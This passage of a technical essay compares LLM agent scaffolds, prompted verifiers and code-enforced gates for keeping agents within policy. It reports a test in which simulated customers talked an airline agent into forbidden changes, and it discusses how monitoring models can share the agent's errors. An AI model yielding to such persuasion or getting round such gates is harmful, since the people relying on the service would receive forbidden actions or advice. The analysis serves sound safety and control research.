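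*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) helps explain why the findings differ. It studied whether a model can learn to work without its scaffold. Models of the same size as the scaffolded original always fell short of it, while larger models, longer chains of reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory, roughly that a fixed number of parallel steps can't decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of any size. Under this assumption, a scaffold that searches step by step can solve problems that a model can't solve with little reasoning. Following a protocol with four questions is a far simpler task, so a strong model faces no comparable theoretical barrier to doing it from a prompt.

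The surrounding program still makes a large difference to how well the strongest models perform on some tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. OpenAI had made the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

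These games don't test explicit dialogue state. If anything, the set-up in which the model keeps its own notes is closer to a self-written state, and it did worse. The better set-up preserves reasoning that nobody outside the company can read, so a clinician couldn't use it to find and correct a wrong entry.

### Equal computation

PolicyGuide compares agents that use very different amounts of computation. In an average telecom conversation, its verifier runs 11.5 times and generates about 2,200 tokens each time, or roughly 25,000 tokens in total, while the agent without a guide has no equivalent step.

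The verifier probably ran with reasoning turned off. Kang and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that the interface accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, which is the default. PolicyGuide's prompt tells the verifier to write out its reasoning step by step before answering. Some of the gain may therefore come from this written reasoning, which the unguided agent had little chance to do if it also used the default.

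"Equal computation" can mean equal calls, tokens or cost, and the choice affects the result of the comparison. Dennis and colleagues' controller made up to 1.7 times as many calls as the prompt-only version. The prompt-only version used about 1.6 times as many tokens, because every call included the whole flow chart, and it cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation. Matching the two on cost would have left money for extra checks in the controller version, which might have reduced its failures.

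*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that procedures written by developers still helped GPT-5.6 Sol, even though a general agent had the same information and tools. It suggests that the specialised agent may use its information better, or may simply do more inference and apply it in better places, or both.

Extra computation can't explain every gain. In Starace's experiment, the two structured scaffolds produced fewer output tokens on the harder questions, averaging about 3,000 compared with 4,800 for the simple loop. Vatsa and Eiers's telecom controller outperformed a well-prompted reasoning model while making far fewer model calls, and the checker in the coding dialogues prevented most relapses without using extra tokens.

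For the strongest models, the remaining benefit may be mostly financial. The telecom controller hardly changed Claude Opus 5.5's success rate but made it about 50 times cheaper to run. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a related result for automatically built scaffolds. With the best of them, the small GPT-5.4-mini outperformed GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. The approach worked best where code could do part of the reasoning, so it suits a fixed procedure better than an open-ended diagnosis.

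### Average quality and binding guarantees

A better model attempts fewer forbidden actions, and a binding gate controls whether the remaining attempts succeed. Suppose an agent would give forbidden advice once in 10,000 calls, and the service handles a million calls a year. About 100 callers a year would receive that advice without a gate, compared with about one if a gate missed 1% of violations. If the next model makes half as many mistakes, the gate will block half as many, but it will still block 99% of those that occur.

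This holds only if the gate's mistakes are independent of the agent's. Code that checks whether four slots contain an answer is independent, as long as the record is right. A second call to the same model may misread the conversation in the same way as the agent. If it accepts half of the forbidden advice for that reason, 50 callers still receive it.

PolicyGuide reduces risk but does not guarantee safety. Kang and colleagues had simulated customers try to persuade the airline agent to make forbidden changes in 80 conversations. The customers succeeded 16 times without a guide, 10 times with PolicyGuard and 7 times with PolicyGuide. Kang and colleagues warn that PolicyGuide should not be the only control on high-stakes actions. This reduction in risk could fade with better models, just as a gain in task quality could, because it depends on how well a model judges the conversation.

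A guarantee in code is also easier to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a prompted model breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 calls, a developer would need about 30,000 test calls with no violations. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, and OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family to tune for. A developer can check a gate by reading its code and testing its few possible inputs, and the gate stays the same when the model changes.

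OpenAI provides a simple control of this kind alongside its advice on shorter prompts. A developer can list all of an agent's tools and restrict the model to some of them at a given moment. OpenAI says this improves safety and predictability and avoids fragile prompts that spell out the order of calls. A chest-pain service could use it to withhold the appointment-booking tool until the history is complete. But the restriction covers only tools, so the model could still recommend an antacid in an ordinary message. To prevent that, the program would have to check each message before sending it.

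Gates become more frustrating to use as models improve, because a growing share of the actions they block are legitimate. Suppose a gate catches every violation but also blocks 2% of permitted actions. About two thirds of its blocks are mistakes if 1% of the agent's attempted actions are forbidden, rising to about 95% if only 0.1% are. Staff who see that many false alarms may start overriding the gate without checking. A gate meant to last through several generations of models should therefore cover only a few serious actions, with conditions that code can check exactly.
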